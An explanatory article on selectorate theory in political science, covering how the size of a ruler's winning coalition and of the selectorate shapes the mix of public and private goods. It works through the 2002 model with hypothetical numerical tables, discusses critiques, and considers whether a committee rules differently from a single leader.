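# Selectorate theory: does the size of a ruler's winning coalition matter more than the number of rulers?

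## What is selectorate theory?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in office and how their efforts to stay there affect the way they spend a country's revenue. Its central claim is that leaders serve the people whose support they need. If those people are few, a leader can reward them directly with contracts, protected businesses or a licence to take bribes. If there are millions of them, direct rewards would be very small for each person, so the leader does better to supply things everybody uses, such as courts, schools and security. Political scientists have used this idea to explain differences between countries in corruption, economic growth, public health and war.

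Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith, four political scientists at universities in the United States, built the theory. The word "selectorate" is older than their work, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical article by Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, returns to its original use in the study of authoritarian governments. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), an early application by the four to war, argues that leaders who depend on many supporters need their policies to succeed, so they put more resources into the wars they fight and make unattractive targets. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) presents the general model. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), a book of more than 500 pages, gives the full statement, with proofs, statistics and case histories. According to Samuel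 Hoff's review, the four had worked on the project for a decade. Most people outside political science who know the theory met it through *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), a popular version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith.

Selectorate theory remains contested. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) grant that reducing the world's constitutions to two numbers could have enormous benefits, but they doubt the statistical evidence and think the model leaves out too much of politics.

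### Residents, selectorate and winning coalition

The theory sorts a country's population into three nested groups. The residents are everyone who lives there. Many of them have no part in choosing the leader, such as children in a modern democracy or peasants in medieval England.

The selectorate, written S, consists of everyone who has some institutional say in choosing the leader, and so a chance of joining the group that keeps the leader in power. That say can be purely nominal, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the theory. The criteria for membership vary from place to place. Gallagher and Hanson list birth, special skill or knowledge, wealth, sex and age as typical criteria. In a one-party state the criterion may be party membership, and under military government it may be rank.

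*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives a case in which the selectorate can be counted exactly. When Richard I of England died on 6 April 1199, there were three candidates for the throne, and 197 barons and the pope chose among them. Those 198 people were the whole selectorate. The paper places the Soviet Union at the other extreme, because almost any citizen there had a chance, though a tiny one, of rising to political prominence. In Saudi Arabia, the royal family has the say, according to Bueno de Mesquita's 2022 talk at Harvard, transcribed in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022).

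The winning coalition, written W, is the minimum number of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office. (Each letter stands for both a group and its size.) According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the leader falls if coalition members defect to a rival and she cannot quickly replace them, and members receive privileges that nobody outside the coalition gets.

W counts only the supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator may have millions of sincere admirers whose support he does not need. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the authors' standard example, every adult had the vote, so the selectorate was very large, but the Republican Guard and Saddam's kinsmen from Tikrit kept him in power. A democratic leader may also win more votes than he needs. Bill Clinton took about 43 per cent of the vote in the American presidential election of 1992, but the authors allow that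 his winning coalition may have been smaller, since George Bush got 38 per cent and Clinton needed only to pass him.

Parliamentary systems can lower the requirement further. A prime minister needs the backing of about half the legislators, and each of those legislators needs at most about half the votes in his or her district. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore conclude in the 2002 article that a prime minister never needs the support of more than about a quarter of the selectorate. By their estimate, the share of the electorate whose support a head of government needs can differ by a factor of two between two clear democracies.

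The basic model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a general counts for no more than a clerk, which is an openly acknowledged simplification. The definitions may also be less useful where there are no working rules of succession. England in 1199 had a list of electors, of a sort, but a coup has none. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful S and W are in authoritarian systems whose formal institutions for changing leaders are missing or do not matter. This is a serious worry because the theory's most striking claims apply to small-coalition governments, where outsiders find it hardest to tell who is in the coalition.

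### Leaders, challengers and the wish to stay in office

In selectorate theory, the leader is whoever controls the state's revenue and decides how to divide it. A challenger is a rival who offers coalition members a better deal if they switch sides. In 1992 Bush was the leader and Clinton the challenger; elsewhere the challenger may be a colonel planning a coup or the head of a revolutionary movement. To take over in the 2002 model, the challenger must both draw away enough of the leader's supporters to leave her with fewer than W and assemble at least W of his own. An unpopular leader can therefore stay in power if no rival can assemble W supporters.

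Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The reasoning given in 2002 was that a politician needs power to achieve any other political end, so a reformer and a thief both have to survive first. In the model, the leader's payoff is the value of holding office plus whatever revenue is left after she has paid for her survival. If she loses office, she gets nothing. She can use the leftover money as she likes. Bueno de Mesquita said in the Harvard talk that she might spend it on civic-minded projects or put it in a Swiss bank account.

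Still, the assumption implies that good intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for good government, a conclusion that the theory's authors accept and advertise. José Morales-Arilla, who moderated the Harvard talk, objected that this leaves very little room for leaders who want to democratise their countries. A defender can answer that the theory concerns what leaders must do to stay in power, and that those who give away too much tend not to last. This answer seems reasonable for leaders under constant threat, but it is weaker for a secure leader with a lot of money left over, since she can spend it as she wishes.

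### Public goods, private goods and predation

Public goods benefit everyone in the society. National defence is the textbook example, and the authors also include property rights, the rule of law, civil liberties, public health and education. Private goods are rewards that the leader can restrict to chosen supporters, such as state-granted monopolies, bribes, immunity from prosecution and, in an economy with shortages, access to the shops that stock foreign goods.

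Most policies mix public and private goods. An army protects everybody, but the contracts to equip it enrich particular firms, and more of the spending becomes a private reward if the government hands the contracts to friends instead of taking open bids. The 2002 article borrows another example from Robert Bates, a political scientist who studied farming policy in Africa. Many governments there set up marketing boards that bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then kept production going with subsidised loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A budget might list both higher crop prices and subsidies as "agriculture", but higher prices would have helped every farmer, while subsidies helped only the farmers the government selected, which gave it something to trade for support.

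Predation here means taking wealth for the ruler and the coalition at the public's expense. The theory's authors more often use the words "kleptocracy" and "corruption", and at one point they call small-coalition leaders "reverse Robin Hoods", who tax the many to reward themselves and the few. Part of this wealth goes to supporters as private goods, and it need not pass through the treasury. Where tax collection works badly, a leader may find it cheaper to let supporters take their rewards directly. The other part is the surplus the leader keeps, which is the revenue left after paying what survival in office requires. The size of the coalition affects both parts, for reasons that depend on what a challenger can credibly promise.

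### Four systems on two dimensions

Because the winning coalition is part of the selectorate, W can never be larger than S. This rules out a large coalition with a small selectorate and leaves three combinations for the four systems the authors discuss most.

| System | Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Large | Large | The United States in 1992 |
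| Rigged-election autocracy | Small | Very large | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Monarchy | Small | Small | England in 1199 |
| Junta | Small | Small | Rule by a small group of officers |

Monarchies and juntas share a position, although one usually has a single person at the top and the other has several. They differ from rigged-election autocracies in the size of the selectorate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a king needs 100 supporters out of 200 eligible nobles, and a dictator needs 100 out of 10 million eligible citizens. W is the same for both, but a noble who helps to overthrow the king has about an even chance (100 in 200) of a place in the next coalition, while a citizen who helps to overthrow the dictator has one chance in 100,000. The dictator's supporters therefore have much more to lose by defecting. This reluctance to defect is called the loyalty norm, and it grows as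 W/S falls. It might also explain why an autocrat would hold elections with universal suffrage, since even votes that decide nothing can signal that almost anyone could replace a disloyal supporter.

The publisher's description of *The Dictator's Handbook* leaves out the size of the selectorate and presents governments as differing only in their number of essential supporters. That is a fair slogan for the popular book, but the theory needs both numbers.

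In their 2001 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave two reasons for not simply speaking of democracies and autocracies. These labels impose a boundary on a matter of degree, and scholars draw that boundary in different places. W and S can in principle take any size, so researchers can ask what a small increase in either would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concede that their measures are crude. Their index of coalition size has only five steps, so the concept is more continuous than the data.

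The more fundamental reason is that "democracy" usually implies a free press, independent courts, civil liberties and legal limits on leaders. According to the theory, a large coalition induces leaders to provide many of these, so including them in the definition would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

The labels can also mislead about a particular country. India holds free and competitive elections, and standard indices rate it highly. But in many Indian constituencies, the authors wrote in 2001, a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons and could neglect the voters themselves. They thought the same of Chicago under Mayor Daley. *The Logic of Political Survival* gives a starker example, Hamid Karzai's interim government in Afghanistan after the American intervention. Karzai depended on a few people from a small pool of tribal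 leaders, so the book describes his government as having a small coalition and a small selectorate. Monarchies and juntas have the same combination, though his government was neither. The authors expected bloc voting to dominate any later Afghan elections.

None of these measurements includes the number of rulers. An American president is one person but has to win tens of millions of votes, while a ruling committee of a dozen officers may need the support of only a few dozen commanders to stay in power. Power is more concentrated in the presidency if we count rulers, but far more concentrated in the committee if we count the people whom the rulers must satisfy. Selectorate theorists hold that how much a government provides for the public, and how much it preys on it, depends much more on the number of necessary supporters than on the number of rulers.

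## Why does a larger coalition get more public goods and leave the ruler less?

In their 2002 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the choice between private rewards and public goods with the example of a leader who has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the society gets a benefit worth $20. If she has 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If she has 100, the same money comes to only $10 each, so they prefer the public good.

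The switch comes at 50 supporters, when each share of the money is also worth $20. The size of the country does not change this number. Suppose that 10,000 people live there (a figure added here for illustration). The public good would be worth $200,000 to them, 200 times what it costs, but a leader with 10 supporters would still do better to hand out the money, because she does not need the support of the other 9,990 people.

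A simpler version of the theory, in the University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), turns this into a general rule. The government can buy a public good at price p, and every citizen values it at 1. The purchase benefits the country as a whole whenever p is less than the population, N, but the leader makes it only when p is less than W, the size of her winning coalition. She therefore turns down every project priced between W and N, and fewer projects fall in that range as her coalition grows.

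Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take an example from the political scientist Gary Cox's work on nineteenth-century Britain. At the start of the century, many parliamentary districts were small, some with only a handful of voters, and the House of Commons dealt mainly with bills that individual members proposed for particular constituents. Reform acts then widened the franchise and redrew the districts. By the end of the century, members of parliament had too many voters to reward them privately. Bribery and private members' bills declined, and government-initiated policy took their place. This fits the argument well, but much else changed in Britain over those decades, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

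### One round of the 2002 model

The $1,000 example has no challenger in it, so nothing stops the leader from keeping the money. The 2002 model adds one. It is a game that repeats indefinitely, and in each round the government has revenue R. A round has three steps:

1. The leader names her coalition and makes an offer, which consists of x units of public goods for everyone and g units of private goods for each coalition member.
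2. The challenger sees her offer, names a coalition of his own and makes a rival offer of the same kind.
3. All members of the selectorate choose between the two at the same time, and the winner carries out his or her offer.

Public goods cost p per unit, and private goods cost 1 per unit for each recipient. A leader who provides x units of public goods and gives each of her W supporters g units of private goods spends m = px + Wg. She keeps the rest of her revenue, R − m. To replace her, the challenger must both break up her coalition and assemble his own. The loser leaves the game permanently, and a new challenger appears in the next round.

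Members of the selectorate also like some politicians more than others, for reasons that range from friendship to shared ideology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this "affinity". Everyone knows who likes the current leader, but no one knows who likes the challenger until he has taken office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the W people who like him most, because they are the cheapest to keep. This new coalition may not include the people who brought him to power.

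Given these rules, the leader picks the W people who like her most. She adds nobody else, because another supporter would cost money without making her safer. The challenger tries to win over the least attached member of her coalition, together with W − 1 outsiders, by offering to spend the entire revenue on them. The leader then gives her coalition just enough to make that member indifferent between the two offers. She wins ties if the challenger has offered everything he has, so she survives.

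Two features of this outcome affect how far we can apply it. No leader in the model ever falls, so any conclusion about how long leaders last is an extension of the model. The model also includes only strategies that depend on the present situation and not on what anyone did in earlier rounds. A new leader, once settled, therefore spends exactly as much as the old one did, and supporters cannot agree to punish a leader for past stinginess.

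### How the leader divides her spending

Let V(x, g) be the value that a coalition member gets from x units of public goods and g units of private goods. Write V_x for the extra value of one more unit of public goods and V_g for the extra value of one more unit of private goods. In equilibrium the leader's spending satisfies

V_x / p = V_g / W

The left side is the value a coalition member gains from one more dollar spent on public goods. A unit costs p dollars, so the dollar buys 1/p of a unit, and every member enjoys all of it. The right side is the value a member gains from one more dollar spent on private goods. The leader has to split that dollar W ways, so each member gets only 1/W of a unit.

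If the two sides differed, the leader could move a dollar from the less valuable use to the more valuable one and keep her supporters equally satisfied for less money. She stops when the sides are equal, which happens because each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before, at least in the cases the model covers.

When the coalition grows, the right side falls because the leader has to split each private dollar more ways, while the left side is at first unchanged. She therefore shifts spending towards public goods until the two sides match again. The condition includes no term for people outside the coalition, who gain from this shift only because the leader cannot supply courts or clean water to her supporters alone.

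The size of the selectorate, S, does not appear in the condition either. It affects how much the leader has to spend to stay in power, while W and p determine how she divides any given amount. The challenger faces the same condition because he also needs W supporters, but he has the advantage of being willing to spend more.

### What a defector stands to lose

Supporters stay with the leader even when a challenger offers the entire revenue and she offers less, because of the loyalty norm, which the king and the dictator with 100 supporters illustrated earlier. The challenger can make a large payment in the round when he takes over, but each of his backers then has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition. The rest get that one payment and afterwards only public goods, like everyone outside the coalition. The leader already has the coalition she wants, so her supporters can count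 on their private goods for as long as she stays in power.

The model makes this comparison exact. Let v(m) be what a coalition member gets in each round when the leader spends m, and let u(m) be what an outsider gets from the public goods alone. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next round is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now. When personal affinities are close to zero, the wavering supporter is indifferent if

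v(m) / (1 − δ) = v(R) + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The left side is the value of staying, v(m) in this round and every later one. On the right, v(R) is the defector's one-time gain from a challenger who spends everything. The rest of the right side is the value of the defector's future, in which he is an insider with probability W/S and an outsider otherwise. The leader spends the m that makes the two sides equal, and that m is less than R because insiders do better than outsiders.

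A larger coalition leaves the ruler a smaller surplus because it makes defection less risky in two ways. Defectors have a better chance of a lasting place under the new leader, since the ratio of coalition to selectorate (W/S) rises. They also lose less if they are excluded, because more of what supporters receive comes from public goods, which outsiders get too. A larger selectorate lowers W/S and lets the leader spend less, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that an autocracy with rigged elections suits leaders best.

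Extra revenue raises spending because it improves the best offer a challenger can make. The model treats revenue, R, as given and leaves out how taxes affect people's willingness to work.

The authors speculate that a leader could save part of her surplus and use it to pay supporters in a bad year, which would help explain why autocrats last. They report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long on average as democratic leaders, and that those who get through the first few years often stay until old age or illness ends their rule. This pattern is consistent with the authors' idea, but it would look much the same if autocrats lasted longer for some other reason, such as better secret police.

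### An illustration with numbers

The 2002 article gives general conditions, and putting numbers into them requires choosing a particular V. The following illustration computes its results from the published conditions, with personal affinities near zero. The numbers are hypothetical and do not describe any country. Let

V = √x + √g

The square roots mean that a supporter needs four times as much of a good to get twice the value from it. *Political Life Cycles*, a recent extension of the theory by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, uses the same function for its examples.

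With this V, the spending-mix condition gives a simple result for s, the public share of spending:

s = W / (W + p)

If W equals p, the leader spends half on each kind of good. It also turns out that an outsider's welfare is exactly the fraction s of an insider's. A defector can therefore expect, in each round after the first, a fraction W/S + (1 − W/S)s of what he would have had by staying. Putting this into the comparison between staying and defecting gives the share of revenue that the leader must spend:

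m/R = [(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(W/S + (1 − W/S)s))]²

The square appears because value rises only with the square root of money. If the leader can keep her supporters with half the value that the challenger offers, she needs only a quarter of the money.

This example uses p = 1,000, δ = 0.9 and a selectorate of 1,000,000. Each round is a year, and annual revenue is $1 billion. The shares do not depend on the amount of revenue, but a specific figure makes them easier to picture.

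| Coalition (W) | Share of revenue spent | Public share of spending | Private reward per supporter | Kept surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 98% | 99.8% | about $4 | $18 million |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 50% | about $16,600 | $967 million |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | about $1 million | $990 million |

In the top row, a defector has a 50 per cent chance of losing his private goods, but they are worth only about $4 a year to him. The threat of exclusion barely affects him, so the leader has to nearly match the challenger's full offer. With 1,000 supporters, a defector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting place and would lose half his welfare without it, so the leader can keep nearly 97 per cent of the revenue.

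Shrinking the coalition from 1,000 supporters to 10 changes the leader's surplus very little, since she was already keeping nearly everything, but it cuts spending on public goods from about $17 million to $100,000. In the top row, the government spends about $980 million on them. Even 10 supporters cost the leader about $10 million a year, because a challenger can always offer them the whole $1 billion at once.

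These amounts also show the difference between a leader's generosity to each supporter and her total spending. Each member of the group of 10 gets about 60 times as much in private rewards as each member of the group of 1,000, although the leader with the smaller group spends less than a third as much overall. In the model, a ruler can therefore keep the support of ten very rich insiders for relatively little money, though a casual observer might suppose she was spending a lot.

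### Why patient supporters get less

In the 2002 model, patient supporters receive less from their leader. This contrasts with the idea, used in a good deal of political science, that patience usually helps people cooperate in repeated games. People who care about the future have more reason to keep a bargain today.

The challenger can offer supporters a windfall in the first round, while the leader can offer them a secure place in the coalition in every later round. The more supporters care about the future, the more they value that secure place relative to the windfall, and the less the leader has to give them to keep their support.

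In the illustration, a leader with 1,000 supporters has to spend 44 per cent of revenue if δ is 0.5, 3.3 per cent if it is 0.9 and about 0.04 per cent if it is 0.99. The effect is much weaker with 500,000 supporters, where the same values of δ give 99.8, 98 and 83 per cent. A secure place in a very large coalition is worth little more than a place outside it, so even patient people will not accept much less to keep it.

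This result probably depends on the assumption that supporters ignore the past. If they could all agree to desert any leader who had ever underpaid them, patient supporters might do better than impatient ones, because they would have more to gain from enforcing the agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that repeated games usually have many equilibria when players can respond to history, and they set those equilibria aside. The model therefore isn't a good reason to believe that short-sighted generals extract more from their presidents than far-sighted ones.

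### Which results depend on the chosen function?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive the directions of change without choosing a particular V. They assume that more of either public or private goods is better, that each extra unit adds less value than the last, that the leader supplies some of both, and that personal affinities are small. They also assume that W is no more than about half of S, because rules that demand more than a majority reverse some of the results. Under these assumptions, they find that a larger W raises public goods relative to private goods and raises the leader's total spending, while a larger selectorate or greater patience lowers total spending.

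The percentages in the illustration are not general in this way, because they depend on the square roots and on the values of p, δ and S. If public goods cost 100,000 per unit instead of 1,000, a coalition of 1,000 would get about 1 per cent of its benefits budget in public goods, rather than half. The table is therefore not evidence that 1,000 is a dangerous number of supporters for a real country to have.

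The 2002 result concerns the quantity of public goods relative to the private goods that each supporter receives. The article also describes it as a rising public share of expenditure, but that does not follow for every V. If V were log x + log g, the leader would meet the spending-mix condition by putting half her budget into each kind of good, whether she had 10 supporters or 500,000. Private rewards per person would still shrink as the coalition grew, because more people would share the same half. (The logarithm would not suit the rest of the model, since it makes a life without private goods infinitely bad.) So the rise in the public share from 1 per cent to 99.8 per cent depends partly on the use of square roots, which amounts to assuming that supporters readily accept more of one kind of good in place of the other.

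The lecture version from the University of Chicago allows another check, because it has no square roots and no repetition. It also treats the challenger's promises differently. In the 2002 model, the people who bring the challenger to power definitely get his first payment. In the lecture version, they have only a W/S chance of receiving any private goods from him at all. When p is below W, the leader has to spend

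(W/S) × (R − p) + p

If revenue is much larger than p, this is roughly W/S of the revenue. A leader who needs half the selectorate would therefore spend about half of what she has, far less than the 98 per cent in the square-root illustration. The directions are the same, however. She spends more as W grows and less as S grows. (The closing list in the slides has the leader's surplus falling as S grows, but this must be a slip, since their own formula and an earlier slide both give the opposite.)

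The lecture version also has an odd consequence that the 2002 model lacks. The challenger offers the public good whenever p is less than S, while the leader offers it only when p is less than W. If p is between W and S, the challenger promises public goods while the leader keeps giving her supporters private ones. The challenger does this because his private promises are worth little when each person has only a small chance of collecting on them. This might describe some reformist opposition movements. It also suggests that their programmes are weak evidence of how they would govern, since a challenger who took power would need to satisfy a coalition of the same size, W.

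In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) make the broader objection that the theory's core assumptions do not by themselves imply that leaders with larger coalitions will rely on public goods. They argue that the published result comes from particular modelling choices, and that these leaders may be more likely to supply club goods, which are benefits shared within a group but withheld from outsiders. If they are right, a large coalition would still spread benefits more widely among supporters, but people outside it could not count on a share.

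### Can a leader promise to keep her supporters?

The loyalty norm requires supporters to trust the leader more than the challenger. In the 2002 model they have a reason to, because the leader already has the people who like her most and would have to pay more if she replaced one of them with someone less attached to her. But the model also assumes that the winner of each round delivers what he or she offered.

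The game theorist Roger Myerson doubts that supporters would believe an absolute ruler's promises so easily. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), he starts from the premise that a leader is tempted to deny past supporters what she owes them. If no third party can judge her, she can credibly recruit only limited support. She does better by organising her supporters into a court that could bring her down, because the threat makes her promises believable. This suggests that the 2002 model may overstate the surplus an unconstrained autocrat keeps. If her supporters expect her to cheat them sooner or later, they value her promise of future rewards less, and she has to pay them more now to compete with the windfall a challenger offers.

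Melnick and colleagues, whose article appeared online in September 2025, relax a related assumption of the 2002 model, that a new leader learns at once whom to keep. In their model she learns gradually, because supporters try to appear likeable. She tells all of them that she trusts them until she drops them. Kim Jong Un ousted his uncle Jang Song-thaek about a year after consolidating power, although Jang had helped him gain it. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet, two had left by the end of 1959 and four more left in 1960.

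Suppose that a new leader would eventually want to keep half of her first coalition, and that in each round she has a 30 per cent chance of identifying any given person she would rather replace. With these invented numbers, a supporter has a 15 per cent risk of losing his place in the first round. For those who remain after five rounds the risk is about 4 per cent, and after ten it is below 1 per cent. Supporters become more loyal as they become more secure, so a long-serving leader can exploit the loyalty norm more than a new one can, gradually reducing what she gives them.

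Melnick and colleagues also add the possibility of a popular revolt. In the 2002 model, the leader buys public goods only to please her coalition. In their model, public goods also make the rest of the population less likely to rebel, so she buys more of them than the condition V_x/p = V_g/W would require. This extra provision shrinks as she stays in office, because loyal supporters are more willing to suppress a revolt and people are then less likely to attempt one.

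The data cover 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one is associated with an increase of about one standard deviation in a combined measure of public goods, private goods and freedom of assembly. Moving from a leader's first year in office to her tenth is associated with a much smaller change, a decline of about 13 per cent of a standard deviation. The finding on time in office is also less secure, because most of the policy results lost statistical significance in tests that compared each leader only with herself at other times.

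Laboratory experiments can test the reasoning more directly, because the experimenter sets the size of the coalition. *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014) found that leaders invested more in public goods under democratic rules than under autocratic rules. Citizens were better off on average under the democratic rules, while leaders earned more under the autocratic ones. An experiment cannot show whether a real government works by the rules of the game, but these results suggest that people need not be unusually calculating to behave as the theory predicts.

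In another experiment, Bausch found that citizens who had backed a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than citizens who had not. Backing a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. This is close to what the loyalty norm assumes, even though the participants had none of the old friendships or family ties that hold real coalitions together. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own payoffs over time, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power.

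## Does it matter in the theory whether one person or a committee rules?

In selectorate theory, the number of rulers has no effect of its own on what a government provides. Each round of the 2002 model has S + 2 players (the S members of the selectorate, one leader and one challenger), and none of the model's equations includes the number of rulers. Gallagher and Hanson list the same players for the version in *The Logic of Political Survival*.

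Many governments have several people at the top, such as a military council or a party's politburo. To apply the theory to them, we have to decide whether the committee members are the people on whom a chair depends or are jointly the leader. The choice matters because W, the size of the winning coalition, may be a handful of people in the first case and hundreds in the second.

### A committee that can dismiss its chair

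Suppose ten generals form a ruling council with a chair, whom any five of the other nine can replace. The chair is the leader and her nine colleagues are the selectorate, so S is 9 and W is 5. The model counts the leader separately from the selectorate, so she has no vote. The committee's size affects the outcome here only because it determines S, while the voting rule determines W.

This reading works only if nobody outside the council could take a seat on it. A committee, the Politburo, ruled the Soviet Union, but the country's selectorate included almost every citizen. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this let the ruling elite easily replace a disloyal insider. By the theory's criteria, the Soviet Union was closer to a rigged-election autocracy than to a junta, regardless of how many people ruled it.

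### A committee that rules jointly

Alternatively, the whole committee can take the leader's place in the theory. Seven generals might control the revenue together, agree on a budget and share what is left over. They would then have to satisfy the officers below them.

In the Harvard talk that Growth Lab transcribed, an audience member suggested that "the leader" could mean the parties in power. The speaker found this reasonable and said the term might also cover two very important positions. But he said that, as a game theorist, he would never model it that way because extra actors would make his life harder.

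In the theory, a perfectly united committee spends the same amount to stay in office as a sole ruler would. Let Ψ be the value of holding office. A sole ruler with revenue R who spends m gets Ψ + R − m, and seven generals who share everything equally each get a seventh of that. Dividing by seven does not change which m is best. The best m is still the smallest amount that stops supporters from defecting, which depends on the supporters and the challenger.

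In the earlier illustration, a sole ruler with 1,000 supporters kept $967 million a year. Seven joint rulers in the same position would keep about $138 million each, and their supporters and the public would get the same amounts as before.

The winning coalition is therefore the officers whose support the generals need, not the seven generals themselves, and W may be much larger than seven. Suppose that each general commands 100 officers and needs 51 of them to stay in command, and that four generals are enough to control the army. The government then needs the support of 204 of the 700 officers. The same reasoning put a prime minister's coalition at a quarter of the voters. If a single dictator needed the same 204 officers, the theory would predict the same budget.

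Choosing the wrong reading could lead to a large error. With the square-root function used earlier and public goods at 1,000 per unit, a coalition of four would get 0.4 per cent of its benefits budget as public goods, and a coalition of 204 about 17 per cent. An outsider who sees only the seven men on the balcony cannot tell which coalition size is correct.

### How a junta differs from a rigged-election autocracy

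The theory does predict a difference between a typical junta and a typical rigged-election autocracy, but that difference comes from the size of the selectorate. In a junta, only a small group of officers is eligible for the coalition, so the loyalty norm is weaker and the leader has to pay coalition members more.

The table uses the same function and values as before (δ = 0.9 and revenue of $1 billion), with personal affinities near zero. The amounts are hypothetical.

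| Coalition and selectorate | Share of revenue spent | Private reward per supporter | Spending on public goods | Kept surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 (junta) | 3.4% | about $3.3 million | about $330,000 | $966 million |
| 10 of 1,000,000 (rigged-election autocracy) | 1.0% | about $1 million | about $100,000 | $990 million |
| 1,000 of 1,000,000 (rigged-election autocracy) | 3.3% | about $16,600 | about $17 million | $967 million |

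With ten supporters in both cases, the junta's leader spends more than three times as much as the autocrat. But public goods make up 1.0 per cent of spending in both, because S does not appear in the condition that determines how the budget is divided. The junta's small selectorate raises spending by about $23 million, of which about $230,000 goes to public goods and the rest to the ten colleagues.

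The number of rulers does not affect this result. A king who needed the support of 10 of 20 eligible nobles would have to spend exactly as much to stay in power as the junta's leader, which is why selectorate theory groups monarchies and juntas together.

Total spending in the bottom row is almost the same as under the junta, but about fifty times as much of it goes to public goods. A leader whose colleagues bargain hard therefore does not necessarily provide much for the public. Political scientists who see an unusually expensive inner circle might conclude that the ruler is under effective control, when that control benefits only the inner circle.

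The leader and her colleagues also disagree about the size of the selectorate. If the junta's leader could widen it from 20 officers to 1,000,000 citizens without changing W, she would keep another $23 million a year, and each of her ten supporters would lose about $2.3 million. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find more generally that a larger selectorate makes coalition members worse off, even if they all keep their places. A chair who starts to promote loyal outsiders, or who gives every citizen a nominal say, therefore threatens her colleagues even before she dismisses any of them. By the same logic, the public has little reason to take sides as long as W stays the same.

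### When more than half must agree to remove the leader

In the 2002 model, a larger W means more supporters for the leader to satisfy only while W is no more than (S + 1)/2, or about half the selectorate. Above that point, the leader can stay in office without W supporters of her own.

A challenger has to assemble W supporters of his own as well as break up the ruler's coalition. When W is large, she can survive more easily by keeping him short of W supporters than by keeping W herself. If she holds S − W + 1 people, only W − 1 remain for the challenger, which is one too few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a blocking equilibrium, as opposed to the holding equilibrium in which she keeps W supporters.

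If a majority of the council's nine voting members can remove the leader, she must keep the support of five colleagues. If removal requires all nine to agree, she needs to keep the support of only one.

The incumbent also has to spend much less, because she divides her offer among S − W + 1 people while the challenger has to divide his among W. The model's conditions for the two equilibria give the following results with the same hypothetical values.

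| Votes needed for removal | Colleagues the leader must keep | Share of revenue spent | Private reward per supporter | Spending on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4.0% | about $8 million | about $200,000 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 0.9% | about $2.9 million | about $26,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.14% | about $1.4 million | about $1,400 |

In this example, the unanimity rule hurts all nine members, although it seems to protect each of them by letting any one member block the leader's replacement. Eight lose any prospect of private rewards under the present leader, and even the one supporter she keeps receives less than a fifth of what each of five supporters would get under majority rule.

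The usual effects of W therefore reverse in this range. Raising W lowers both total spending and the ratio of public to private goods, and leaves people outside the coalition worse off. The effects of S also reverse, because adding members to the selectorate while W stays fixed forces the leader to keep the support of more people. The authors speculate that systems requiring such large majorities are rare because members of the selectorate have good reason to oppose them.

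All of this assumes that the challenger must assemble W supporters of his own. Germany's constructive vote of no confidence imposes a requirement of this kind, since parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. But many councils could presumably dismiss a chair before agreeing on a successor.

In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider what happens if the leader falls whenever she has fewer than W supporters, regardless of how many the challenger has. The blocking equilibrium then disappears. If she needed five supporters and kept exactly five, a single defection could remove her, and the challenger could offer that one person the entire revenue. She might therefore keep extra supporters so that he had to win over more than one. Under the appendix's condition and the values used here, her cheapest choice is to keep six of the nine and spend about 19 per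 cent of revenue, compared with 4 per cent when the challenger needed five supporters himself.

Unanimity has the opposite effect if it is required to keep the leader rather than to remove her. Suppose she needs the continuing consent of all nine members. A challenger could offer everything to one of them, and she could not match that offer for all nine, so no leader could survive for long under this rule. A committee's strength therefore depends on the exact rule for keeping or removing the leader as well as the number of seats.

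People must also obey the rule, so the doubts that *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises about W and S are especially relevant to juntas. A charter may require five votes out of nine, but if two members with tanks can arrest the other seven, W is not really five.

### Members with unequal power

The model gives every member of the selectorate the same weight and every coalition member the same private reward, but real committees often include someone whose support is worth several ordinary votes, such as the commander of the troops in the capital.

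Little changes if the commander counts as three colleagues and costs three times as much. But if no government could survive without him, he would have a place in any challenger's coalition. The fear of exclusion that keeps the others loyal would not affect him, so the leader would have to match the challenger's immediate offer to him in full. In the junta with ten supporters, an equal share of that offer is about $99 million in private goods, so the commander would cost roughly $100 million a year, while each of the others would still cost about $3.3 million. He might cost even more if the challenger could offer him a larger share than the rest.

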